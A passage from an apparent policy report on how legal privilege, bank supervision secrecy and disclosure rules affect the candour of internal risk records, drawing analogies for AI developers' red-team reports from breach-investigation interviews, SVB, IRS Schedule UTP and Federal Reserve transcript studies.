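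Rakoff found it harder to decide whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice. He suggested that Claude might have counted as the lawyers' agent, like the accountant in *Kovel*, if they had told Heppner to use it. Work-product protection failed partly because no lawyer had asked for the reports.

Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that some commentators overstated the decision, which applied ordinary privilege rules and did not make every use of AI a waiver. Judges also disagree on the work-product question. Rakoff declined to follow a 2021 ruling from his own district that protected material prepared without a lawyer's direction. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists *Warner v. Gilbarco* as a case in which a court protected AI-assisted work product.

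Confidentiality might be less of a problem for AI developers, whose staff can use the company's own models on internal systems. But an engineer who asks a model whether a flaw is serious is still not consulting a lawyer. Cox and Dabdoub advise companies to set up approved AI tools for legal work and to treat everything typed elsewhere as an ordinary business record.

### In-house lawyers in the EU

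The EU recognises a similar privilege, but it does not cover communications with in-house lawyers in the European Commission's competition investigations, as the EU's highest court confirmed in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010). A recent policy brief concluded that extending the privilege to them would not be justified, according to Mondaq's *EU Competition Law Investigations*.

The limit probably also applies under the AI Act, although the courts have not settled this yet. White & Case's *Navigating legal professional privilege under EU law in the age of AI* explains that EU privilege began in competition law but now covers legal advice in any field. Baker McKenzie's *European Union Competition Investigations* considers it highly likely that the privilege also applies under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. If the AI Office must respect the same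 privilege, it will presumably apply the same limit.

EU privilege covers only independent lawyers who have qualified in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). An American developer therefore could not use it to withhold a memo from a general counsel in San Francisco, or from an outside law firm whose lawyers had qualified only in the United States. Companies may also withhold documents they prepared exclusively to seek advice from a qualifying lawyer, but a red-team report that engineers also use to fix a model would not qualify. France and Belgium protect some in-house advice under national law, but White & Case notes that these rules operate separately from the EU's.

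### What legal control did to breach investigations

The best evidence on how this legal strategy affects technical work comes from Schwarcz and colleagues. Between 2020 and 2022 they interviewed 69 people who deal with cyberattacks, including forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and 23 lawyers. They reached lawyers at 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, and investigators at 65% of the comparable security companies. Interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. A researcher took notes because recording made participants uncomfortable, and the team later sent everyone a summary to correct.

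Interviews can show how people work and why they say they work that way, but the researchers acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common a practice is or what causes it. The team did not count reports or measure whether companies without reports later had more breaches. The participants also had commercial interests, since lawyers sell confidentiality and investigators sell reports and follow-up work.

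None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator guessed that lawyers requested a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to record everything that had gone wrong. Other investigators also said that reports had become less common.

Several lawyers blamed the *Capital One* decision for the decline in written reports. One recalled getting them in about 75% of cases before the decision and in no more than 25% afterwards. Another had told investigators not to write reports and had received none since the decision. Cost may also have played a part, because keeping paperwork to a minimum saves money. The lawyers most likely to forbid reports specialised in breaches and got much of their work from insurers, often at low hourly rates.

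Weaker privilege can discourage candour, as the invented figures from the earlier example illustrate. Suppose that a lawyer-run version of the candid report is worth $150,000 to the company instead of $200,000, because fewer engineers read it, and that the chance of a plaintiff seeking it is 15%. If privilege holds in nine cases out of ten, the expected legal cost is $30,000 (15% × 10% × $2 million) and the company gains $120,000. If privilege holds in only half of cases, the expected cost rises to $150,000 and the gain disappears. The company would then choose a bland report, which would still be worth $30,000 without privilege.

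When lawyers did allow a report, nearly all of them helped to write it. One asked for no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable, even though an engineer needs to know which server was vulnerable. Lawyers did have a fair point about early theories, which often turn out to be wrong. In one case, a chief executive was sure that the attackers had got in through the IT director's computer, until timestamps showed that the breach had begun earlier.

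Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company's security had been good, and several said they would be unlikely to ask for one if security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely. As a result, companies were least likely to have a written account of the failures they could learn the most from.

Many lawyers also avoided getting written recommendations from investigators. One worried that an investigator would list nine improvements, the client would make only three, and one of the other six would have prevented the next attack. Some lawyers passed on the advice orally or summarised it in their own memos. Investigators compared this to a game of telephone, and one said he could not read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block. Without a report, IT managers found it harder to persuade their superiors to pay for better security.

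The investigations also suffered. Some lawyers preferred to hire a security company that had never worked for the client. This strengthened the claim to privilege, but the investigators had to learn the network during an emergency. Other lawyers required investigators to include a lawyer in every email and call. Technical staff sometimes had to leave a call once they had answered the lawyers' questions. One investigator warned that short-lived evidence could disappear while he waited for a lawyer to pass on a request.

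The effects were milder before a breach. Most participants thought companies would continue testing their security even though the results were hard to keep confidential, because the benefits far outweighed the legal risk. Lawyers mainly changed the tone by removing dramatic warnings, though one left an alarming assessment as a draft so that no final version would exist.

Most AI red-teaming resembles these earlier tests because it takes place before anyone is harmed. If developers behave similarly, they will keep testing and writing reports, but will word the reports more softly. That would fit the prediction that fear of lawsuits changes the wording of records before it reduces their number. Investigations after a serious AI incident might follow the other pattern, with lawyers in charge and no final report.

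Insurers almost never received written findings, even though they often paid for the investigation. Lawyers usually answered their factual questions by phone. One broker said lawyers would show insurers slides but not let them take photographs. Insurers generally put up with this because they would also have to pay if waiving privilege helped a plaintiff win. One underwriter said that after heavy ransomware losses in 2020, the company had to rebuild its pricing model from the underwriter's own understanding, without real data. A few insurers had started to push back, including one that refused to pay a claim until it saw the report.

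Regulators' success in getting information depended largely on their power over the company. One law firm never gave them documents and offered to answer questions orally instead. One lawyer always complied with SEC requests because clients had other business with the agency. Many lawyers saw little point in complying with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which they thought would either lack the staff to bring a case or punish the company however much it cooperated. The FTC also often asked for anything a company had given to other agencies, which made one lawyer more cautious about sharing information with the police.

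Courts disagree about whether a company that shows a privileged report to a regulator can still withhold it from private plaintiffs, except where a statute settles the question, as one does for banks. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a special privilege for breach investigations that would survive such sharing, along with new duties to disclose evidence. Rules about sharing reports can't help if no report was written, though, and one regulator had almost stopped asking for reports because there usually wasn't one.

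A state insurance regulator had much less trouble. It could usually compel insurers to share information about their breaches, because it could threaten to revoke their licences. The interviews do not show whether those insurers also wrote more candidly.

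## How do bank supervisors get to see candid records?

US bank supervisors, like the insurance regulator that Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed, can threaten a company's licence but rarely have to. Their examiners can read nearly everything a bank writes about its risks, and secrecy rules keep journalists and plaintiffs from seeing most of what banks and examiners share with each other.

Three federal agencies do most bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises some state banks and the companies that own banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most of the remaining state banks.

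### What examiners can read

Examiners may review all books and records on a bank's premises, including board minutes, internal audits and emails, according to the Federal Reserve's *Access to Books and Records of Financial Institutions During Examinations and Inspections* (1997), a letter to its supervisory staff. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* explains that bank regulators can also interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full and examine their files. Privilege usually limits such interviews in investigations by the SEC or the Justice Department.

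Examiners also return, normally at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks that qualify. The agencies extended the 18-month cycle to more community banks in September 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks*, 2026). At the largest banks, teams of examiners work all year.

Suppose a risk officer warns the board that the bank has lent too much to property developers. An examiner can read the warning in the board's papers, ask the directors what they did about it, and check their answer against the next year's minutes and loan files. If the minutes record only that the board "discussed lending", the examiner can ask the risk officer what she said. A bank therefore gains less from keeping bland records than it would if the regulator saw only one document and never returned.

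Most disagreements end without a formal case. In 1991, a bad year for American banks, the OCC issued 83 cease-and-desist orders and supervised about 3,800 national banks, or roughly one order for every 46 banks. A bank that shows an examiner an unflattering memo can usually expect only a demand to fix the problem, though the agencies may use what they find in an examination to support penalties.

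### Keeping the records secret

Confidential supervisory information is material from bank supervision that may be disclosed only through permitted channels. It includes examination reports, letters between the bank and its supervisor, and the supervisor's memos. A bank may generally share it with its directors, staff, lawyers and auditors, but needs the supervisor's permission to show it to most other people. When a judge ordered one bank to produce 12 years of examination reports for him to inspect in private, the OCC directed the bank's lawyers not to comply.

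Journalists cannot get the reports through a public-records request either. Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act covers anything "contained in or related to" examination reports, including factual material.

Opposing parties in court have a better chance of getting the records. Judges developed the bank examination privilege, which lets a regulator withhold its opinions and recommendations about a bank. The leading decision is the D.C. Circuit's *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992). Shareholders had sued Fleet/Norstar, a banking group, alleging that its officers had misled them about bad loans in 1989 and 1990. They wanted the examiners' reports as an independent account of what the officers knew. A district judge ordered the agencies to produce any reports they had already given to Fleet, and suggested that agencies stop sending banks reports they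 wanted to keep secret.

The appeals court rejected that reasoning because a bank can't fix problems it hasn't been told about. It described supervision as a continuous, mostly informal exchange in which managers must be open with examiners and examiners must be frank about their concerns. The court thought both sides would be less candid if outsiders could read the exchange. It cited earlier rulings for this, but no evidence of how bankers or examiners behave.

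The privilege does not cover facts, so the court upheld an order to produce the factual parts of examiners' notes from interviews with Fleet's staff. If an employee told an examiner that a property valuation was two years out of date, the shareholders could probably read that. A judge can also override the privilege for good cause, after weighing the relevance of the evidence, whether it is available elsewhere, the seriousness of the case, the government's role, and the risk of making government employees timid. None of these factors directly concerns the candour of the bank's staff.

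Only the regulator can claim the privilege, and it may not apply in a lawsuit based on state law. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* describes a case against Porter Bancorp in which a federal court in Kentucky applied state law and found the Federal Reserve's and FDIC's examination records unprotected. The parties settled before the court could reconsider. In a Texas case involving federal law, West Virginia's law would have kept its regulator's records secret, but the court applied the weaker federal privilege and found good cause to override it.

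| Rule | What it protects | Against whom | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on disclosing confidential supervisory information | Examination reports, supervisory letters and agency memos | Almost everyone outside the bank and the agency | Courts may still order disclosure |
| Exemption 8 | Anything in or related to examination reports | People making public-records requests | Does not decide what a court may order |
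| Bank examination privilege | The regulator's opinions and recommendations | Opposing parties in court | Facts, good cause and many state-law cases |
| Selective-waiver statute, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x) | Documents that are already privileged | Opposing parties in court | Ordinary risk records |

None of these rules stops a plaintiff from asking the bank for its own risk memos. In *Lundy v. Interfirst Corp* (1985), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the Comptroller did not claim a privilege over documents the bank had submitted for its regular examination. Similarly, the OCC's current proposal would treat a bank's business plan as confidential supervisory information when the copy is in the OCC's files, but not when it is on the bank's own computers.

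The risk officer's warning about property loans is therefore as open to discovery as if no examiner had read it. The secrecy rules mainly ensure that showing it to the examiner doesn't increase the bank's exposure in lawsuits. A bank that would have written blandly because of lawsuits alone would still do so under these rules.

### Privileged documents and selective waiver

Until 2006, a bank that showed an examiner a privileged document risked letting litigants obtain it too. In a 1997 letter, the Federal Reserve reported that some banks were withholding documents as privileged, and that some feared shareholders, customers or other potential litigants would get hold of whatever examiners took away. It thought its examination powers might override privilege, but admitted that the law was unclear.

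The banks had reason to worry, because most federal appeals courts that considered the question had rejected selective waiver, which lets a company show a privileged document to a regulator without losing the privilege against anyone else. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* describes a case in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had given privileged documents to a defence audit agency. MIT argued that it had no choice, but the court replied that it had chosen to become a defence contractor. A court could have applied similar reasoning to a bank, since it had chosen to go into banking.

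Congress settled the issue for banks in October 2006 by adding subsection (x) to section 1828 of the banking code. If a bank shows an examiner an email containing its lawyer's advice, it can still withhold the email from a plaintiff. The subsection creates no new privilege, so it does not protect a risk assessment that was never privileged.

When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it did not add the agency to the subsection. The bureau issued its own rule on privileged documents in 2012, but banks could not be sure that courts would follow it. Congress added the bureau to the subsection that December, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1828*.

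The statute leaves open whether a bank must hand over its lawyers' advice. The OCC's chief counsel wrote in 2001 that examiners' authority to review a bank's records was "plenary" and extended to privileged ones. Seven law firms dispute this in a joint memorandum (Cleary Gottlieb, Covington & Burling, Davis Polk, Debevoise & Plimpton, Simpson Thacher, Sullivan & Cromwell and WilmerHale's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*). They argue that only an explicit act of Congress can override the privilege, and that the Justice Department and the SEC investigate companies without overriding it. The firms have an obvious interest in protecting lawyers' advice, but they make a fair point that banks are under pressure to comply, since a bank that refuses will have to deal with the same supervisor next year.

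In the United Kingdom, section 413 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 prevents the financial regulators from using their powers under the act to demand confidential legal advice or documents created for litigation, unless someone holds them to further a crime. Firms must still be open and cooperative with their regulators, and can choose to share privileged documents. English courts have allowed firms to do this without losing the privilege against others, as in a 2015 ruling involving the Royal Bank of Scotland.

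British regulators supervise large banks without a right to read the banks' legal advice, so that right can't be essential. But the American approach gives banks less reason to send ordinary risk work through lawyers, because examiners expect to see it even if they do. Nobody seems to have compared how candidly banks write in the two countries.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. That April, the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of the bank, which can help show whether examiners lacked candid records.

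When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2021 examiners had identified serious weaknesses in how it planned for a loss of deposits. In 2022 they downgraded its management rating, then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement that they never finished. They were also planning to downgrade its rating for interest-rate risk.

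The review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they found. Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching conclusions. More candid minutes would have done little to relieve that pressure.

Silicon Valley Bank's records could mislead examiners. In April 2022 the bank changed a model to assume that customers would keep their deposits there for longer, which lowered its measured interest-rate risk but not its actual risk. When its tests showed that it might run short of cash in a crisis, it made the tests' assumptions less conservative. Examiners could discover these changes by comparing the old and new models, but they had to make the comparison and then insist on a better answer from the bank.

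SVB's collapse shows that supervisors' access to damning records is not enough to prevent a bank from failing, but one case cannot show how well the system works elsewhere. Successful supervision is hard to see, partly because the records are secret, and a bank that hid its problems well might never appear in a review like this one.

### Private messaging apps

A different weakness is that staff can discuss business on channels their firms don't preserve. US securities firms, including those owned by banks, must keep their staff's business messages. From December 2021 to January 2025, the SEC imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on more than 100 firms that had failed to preserve business messages employees sent by personal text, WhatsApp and similar apps. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, imposed more than $1 billion in separate penalties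 for similar failures.

JPMorgan's securities business was the first in the series, paying $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the derivatives regulator in December 2021. It admitted that employees had often discussed business on personal devices since at least 2018, and that managers responsible for enforcing the rules had done so themselves. It had not searched those devices when it received document requests in other SEC investigations, so investigators may have missed evidence. In September 2022 the SEC announced another $1.1 billion in penalties against 16 firms.

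The cases show that even closely supervised firms can breach a legal duty to keep records on a large scale for years. The motives are less clear. Some employees probably wanted to avoid leaving evidence, but others were answering clients who preferred WhatsApp, and the pandemic moved many conversations onto phones. The penalties were for failing to keep messages, whatever their content, so the penalty totals don't measure how much discussion of risk had moved to private apps.

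These cases also mainly concerned securities and derivatives rules, and were brought by agencies that regularly sue. So they cannot show whether staff would hide the same messages from a bank examiner, though they do resemble the case of Google's disappearing chats.

### The case against secrecy

Depositors and investors could not read the warnings about SVB until the Federal Reserve released them after the bank had failed. Earlier publication might have pushed the bank to fix its problems or started the run sooner. The secrecy also kept outsiders from seeing how slowly the supervisors were acting.

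Other critics think supervisors have used confidentiality to conceal overly harsh treatment of banks. In a June letter to the agencies, Senator Bill Hagerty (2026) accepted that some confidentiality helps banks speak candidly, but argued that the agencies had abused it. His main example was a set of FDIC letters telling banks to "pause" or refrain from offering services connected to digital assets. Because the letters were confidential supervisory information, the banks could not publish them, which made it harder to challenge the policy in court or alert Congress. He also complained that in 2022 the head of a regional Federal Reserve bank had cited confidentiality in refusing to answer a senator's questions. According to the senator's staff, the bank's head had previously acknowledged that the information was not confidential.

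Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had warned in January that the rules could shield abusive supervision and discourage banks from telling each other about fraud, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026).

Hagerty proposes letting banks show confidential material to members of Congress, the Treasury and certain business contacts. This would help mainly with excessive supervision, because a bank would have good reason to reveal an unfair order but little reason to reveal that its supervisor had let a serious problem go unaddressed for two years.

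### The 2026 proposals

The FDIC proposed looser disclosure rules at the end of June 2026, and the OCC followed on 3 August. The OCC (2026) said it had observed that its broad definition of secret information and its warning about criminal penalties discouraged banks from deciding for themselves what the rules covered and from asking permission for legitimate disclosures. But it cautioned that too much disclosure would make banks apprehensive about sharing information and make it harder for examiners to criticise them. It gave no measurements of either effect.

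The OCC's proposal would let banks share confidential supervisory information without asking first in six situations, including when the recipient is an affiliated company, a possible merger partner or a candidate for a senior job. It would also remove the warning about criminal penalties from the agency's rules. Both proposals would confirm that a bank's own business documents in its possession generally fall outside the restrictions.

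Some of the conditions are strict. A bank could show the information to no more than two potential partners in a given merger, and most recipients would have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Service providers would also have to accept the OCC's enforcement powers. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) warns that this requirement could make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors. The firm also doubts that either proposal settles how to treat internal bank documents that discuss regulatory problems, which are often the ones that matter most.

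Under the change that offers the public the most, the OCC would release records on request once they were 25 years old, unless it had good cause to withhold them. It reasons that by then most of the people involved will have left and the criticisms will be out of date, so releasing the records is unlikely to make today's conversations less candid. Central banks that publish old transcripts of their meetings rely on a similar argument. Historians would benefit, but the records would come out much too late to help anyone correct a supervisor's current mistakes.

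Comments on the OCC's proposal closed on 5 October, and neither the OCC nor the FDIC appears to have issued a final disclosure rule since. In August, the two agencies finalised a different rule, which directs examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the agencies want less attention to "process and documentation concerns". This change might have helped at SVB, where examiners raised many issues about governance but were slow to act on interest rates. It could also weaken a bank's incentive to keep good records, if examiners are less likely to object to poor ones.

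### Reading without taking copies

Hackers may obtain information that a regulator intends to keep secret. In 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had gained access to highly sensitive information, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026). Under a joint statement the three agencies issued on 16 July 2026, examiners may read such information at the bank instead of transferring it to the agency's systems, and they keep access to it throughout the examination, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026).

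The bank's managers identify the documents they consider highly sensitive, and the agency decides whether those documents need extra protection. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) lists detailed penetration test results as one example of such documents. In these tests, specialists try to break into the bank's computer systems, so the results are probably the closest thing a bank has to an AI developer's red-team report.

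Examiners may also view documents directly on the bank's systems, or accept redacted or summarised versions, which can reveal much less. For example, the full results of a security test might show that testers broke into the bank's systems within an hour, whereas the bank's summary might mention only that they "identified opportunities for improvement".

The agencies promised to tell affected banks within 72 hours about a serious breach of confidential supervisory information. Orrick explains that the 72 hours start only once an agency has reason to believe a breach occurred and has identified the affected banks. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, points out that a binding rule gives banks only 36 hours to report their own serious breaches, while nobody can enforce the agencies' promise.

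### What an AI regulator would lack

No AI regulator examines developers repeatedly in this way. California's Office of Emergency Services sees only summaries, and the European Commission has no examiners who routinely read a developer's minutes and return a year later to see what changed. Bank examiners can also compare thousands of banks, which helps them notice an audit that looks too clean, but an AI regulator would have only a handful of leading developers to compare.

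None of these regulators has general licensing power over AI developers either, so a developer doesn't need their permission to stay in business. A bank, by contrast, needs a charter to operate and its supervisor's approval to merge, which gives it reasons well beyond the fine for any one violation to stay on good terms with its supervisor.

Banks have a **long relationship** with their supervisors, and decades of experience have shown them that bad news rarely leads to a formal case. AI developers have had a few months of formal requests from Brussels and a lawsuit from California's Attorney General, so they would be unwise to assume that an embarrassing record will lead only to a private conversation.

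AI regulators also lack a selective-waiver statute written for them, although the one for bank supervisors may cover New York's new AI office. That statute, section 1828(x), applies when "any person" submits information to a state bank supervisor in the course of its supervisory or regulatory work. The AI office will be part of New York's bank supervisor, so a developer could argue that it can show the office a privileged report without losing the privilege. But Congress wrote the provision with banks in mind, and a cautious lawyer would want a court to accept the argument before relying on it.

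## Has anyone measured whether people record less when others will read it?

Judges and bank supervisors have assumed, without measuring it, that bankers would be less open if outsiders could read their records. A few researchers have tested this in other settings by comparing people's behavior before and after someone new could read their records. The best studies concern American companies' tax reserves and the Federal Reserve's meetings on interest rates. The tax case is closer to AI regulation because the new reader was a government agency that kept the information confidential but could use it against the company.

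### A company's list of its own weak points

A large company's tax return contains many debatable judgements, such as whether to treat the proceeds of a sale as a capital gain or as ordinary income. The company must set aside a reserve of money for disputes it may lose with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, and its auditor checks that the reserve is large enough. The documents behind the reserve, known as tax accrual workpapers, list each doubtful item with an estimate of what it could cost. They resemble a risk register in which every risk is a challenge from the IRS.

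*United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984) arose after a routine audit of the oil company Amerada Hess turned up $7,830 in questionable payments. The IRS opened a criminal investigation and demanded the entire file of the company's auditor. An appeals court refused to let the IRS have the auditor's workpapers, fearing that companies would otherwise hide their doubts from their auditors.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, although it recognised that the workpapers "pinpoint the 'soft spots'" on a tax return. It reasoned that an auditor cannot take a company's word for the size of its reserve. If managers held information back, the auditor would have to qualify its opinion of the accounts or decline to give one, which would alarm investors. The justices thought that no responsible management would risk this to protect a doubtful tax position. They cited no evidence of what companies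 told their auditors. They were also somewhat reassured by the IRS's manual, which by then allowed agents to request such papers only in "unusual circumstances" and with a senior official's approval.

Twenty-five years later, a similar dispute arose over workpapers that the aerospace and defence company Textron had prepared itself. Its spreadsheets listed each debatable item on its tax return, the amount at stake and the IRS's percentage chance of winning. Textron multiplied the amount by the chance to set its reserve, so a $10 million item with a 30% chance of defeat would add $3 million. The spreadsheets were frank enough to put the IRS's chances at 100% for some items, according to the opinion reproduced in Tax Notes' *Textron Inc. et al. v. U.S* (2009).

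The IRS asked for the spreadsheets after discovering that a Textron subsidiary had made nine deals of a kind the agency considered a potential tax shelter. In each, the subsidiary bought equipment from a foreign utility or transit operator and leased it back to the seller the same day. Textron refused, claiming work-product protection because the spreadsheets estimated its chances in possible lawsuits.

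In August 2009 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the IRS by three votes to two. The majority held that Textron had prepared the papers for its financial statements, not for litigation. It saw no danger of a chilling effect, because securities law and auditing rules would ensure that companies went on preparing such papers carefully "in their present form". The two dissenting judges replied that the law required Textron to report only a total, backed by some evidence, and did not require its lawyers to give a percentage for every item or write notes explaining their reasoning. The dissenters expected lawyers to write less of this down once they knew the IRS could read it.

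The Supreme Court declined to hear Textron's appeal. In its brief opposing the appeal, the Justice Department argued that auditors demand documentation even when a company sees no chance of a successful challenge, because the company must then justify a reserve of zero.

The majority and the Justice Department had a good argument that the workpapers would continue to exist. The dissenters were more concerned with how much the lawyers would say in them, which an auditing rule requiring "some evidence" does not determine.

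### What companies did when the IRS asked for the list

In 2010 the IRS introduced Schedule UTP ("uncertain tax position"). A company must list and describe on it every federal tax position for which it has recorded a reserve in its audited accounts, along with any it expects to litigate. Companies with at least $100 million in assets had to file it from 2010, and smaller ones from 2012. According to The Tax Adviser (2011), the IRS wanted a tool for choosing which returns to examine, and it revised its policy of restraint on workpapers when it released the final version of the schedule.

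A weakness of the rule was that a company's own accounting largely determined what it had to disclose. If the company with the $10 million item records its $3 million reserve, it has to include the item on a list for the IRS. Before 2010, the reserve would have appeared only as part of a total covering many items and countries. But if the company can persuade its auditor that the item needs no reserve, it can usually leave the item off the list and report a higher profit, without changing its tax return.

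Companies could instead have stopped claiming doubtful tax benefits, which a former IRS commissioner said was one of the aims. Earlier researchers had noticed that reserves fell after 2010, but they could not tell which response caused the drop because companies' federal tax payments are not public.

Towery (2017), in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting*, solved this problem by using confidential tax returns. She matched the returns to public accounts for 2007 to 2011, a method described in an earlier summary of the research, *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures of Tax Uncertainty*. Since the rule covered large companies first, she could compare them with their own past and with smaller companies that did not yet have to file. If companies had given up doubtful claims, their federal tax payments should have risen.

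Companies reported lower reserves but did not claim fewer tax benefits, so Towery concluded that they had changed their accounting to keep items off the schedule. Reserves fell further at companies that the IRS audits continually. They had the most to fear from listing an item, because the IRS was already committed to examining their returns.

The study is limited because federal tax payments are an indirect measure of how aggressive a company's claims are, and the data include only two years under the new rule. *Does Schedule UTP Have Uniform Long-Run Effects on Corporate Tax Planning?* follows companies up to 2013 and also reports that they recorded significantly lower uncertain tax benefits, while the rate of tax they paid in cash did not change.

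The lower reserves may also reflect a correction of earlier overestimates. Wu (2022) found that companies had been setting aside too much before 2010 and that their reserves became more accurate afterwards. Financial analysts also became better at forecasting companies' tax rates. A company with excessive reserves might well have reduced them once it had to describe each item to an examiner. Some companies may have corrected exaggerated doubts while others concealed real ones, and it is impossible to distinguish the two from an average.

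About half of the companies that filed schedules listed a single position, and the rest averaged two, according to Strategic Finance. It considered this surprising because companies' reserves typically come to 1% or 2% of their assets. At a company with $10 billion in assets, that would mean reserves of $100 million or more for one or two positions. The reserves also cover taxes owed to other governments, which partly explains why they are so large relative to the few positions listed.

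The Supreme Court had relied on auditors to keep companies honest about their reserves, but if Towery is right, auditors left companies more discretion than the justices expected. The change happened even though the IRS did not publish the schedules, apparently because the IRS could use them to demand more tax. This supports the expectation that a regulator's promise of secrecy does less to encourage candour when the regulator can also penalise the company, though Towery did not compare the IRS with any other reader.

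California's SB 53 has a similar weakness, because a developer's summaries cover only the problems the developer chooses to assess as catastrophic risks. A team could keep a worrying result out of the summaries by recording it as an ordinary engineering fault, without changing the model.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, are a rare example of people who believed nobody was keeping a full record of their discussions and then learned that somebody was. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, but members thought staff later erased the tapes and kept no other full record. In October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open, most members discovered that staff had also kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts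 after a five-year delay, and it formally extended the policy to future meetings in February 1995.

Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The meetings were taped in full, so members could keep a remark off the record only by leaving it unsaid or saying it somewhere else.

Meade (2005) read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each member agreed with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. Members who had a vote that year disagreed in 11.8% of 728 recorded opinions, and those without a vote disagreed in 19.3% of 477. The formal votes showed considerably less disagreement and were usually close to unanimous.

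Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used such data and found that the decision to publish had made members less willing to dissent. An earlier version of the paper (2004) reports the effect both for opinions on the current interest rate and for opinions on the "bias", the committee's indication of where rates might go next. In a column quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?* (2008), they wrote that transparency had "deadened the debate" and reduced challenges to Greenspan.

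However, comparing the years before and after 1993 can mislead because the economy also changed. Members may have disagreed less because they had less to disagree about.

### Preparation and conformity

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, pointed out that publication could also improve a debate. A member who expects outsiders to judge her expertise has reason to prepare more thoroughly, but also to avoid standing out. They tried to measure both effects.

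The researchers used a computer program to sort the committee's vocabulary into 40 topics, or groups of words that tend to occur together, such as words about inflation or trade. The program estimated what share of each member's remarks belonged to each topic. They analyzed the two main parts of a meeting separately. Members come to the discussion of the economy with prepared remarks, but in the policy discussion they have to respond to the chairman's proposal and to each other.

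Hansen and colleagues treated three things as signs of preparation: how many numbers a member used, how much of her time she spent on data-related topics, and how wide a range of policy topics she covered. They treated making fewer statements, asking fewer questions and keeping to the same topics as everyone else as signs of conformity. They also estimated how likely each member was to be agreeing with Greenspan. They used Meade's hand-coded opinions to learn which topics were associated with dissent, then applied that pattern to everyone's remarks.

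In the policy discussion, the average member spoke 30% more words after the change but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, so members gave longer speeches and conversed less. Woolley and Gardner studied the same change in *The effect of “sunshine” on policy deliberation* and, according to Hansen and colleagues, also found fewer speakers per 100 words of transcript. But the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions.

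To deal with such problems, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with more experienced ones. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more, while a recession or a change in editing should affect everyone. The comparison covers 1989 to 1997 and the 19 members who were serving in October 1993. The table shows how much more a member's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the average before the change.

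| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Share of time on data topics | +24% | No clear change |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Estimated probability of agreeing with Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newer members also raised topics in the first discussion that their colleagues did not, but kept to a narrower range of topics in the second. They seem to have come better prepared and then argued less.

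Hansen and colleagues believe that the better preparation mattered at least as much as the conformity. Their evidence is a measure of influence, which rises when other members later take up the topics a person has raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan. But a committee can take up a newcomer's topic and still reach a bad decision about it, and they acknowledge that their results do not show that monetary policy improved.

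Hansen and colleagues also tested their method by pretending the change happened in October 1990. If the method was measuring the effect of publication, it should have found nothing. Only one measure of how members spoke showed a statistically significant effect, but newer members' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy appeared to rise by 47.5%, almost exactly as much as after the real change. They attribute this to chance. Even so, the rise in the use of numbers after the real change is less convincing than the increase in agreement with Greenspan, which did not appear in the false test.

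The evidence on dissent also has a weakness. In a test that used Meade's hand-coded opinions instead of the computer's estimates, the difference between newer and more experienced members was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

### Moving the argument out of the room

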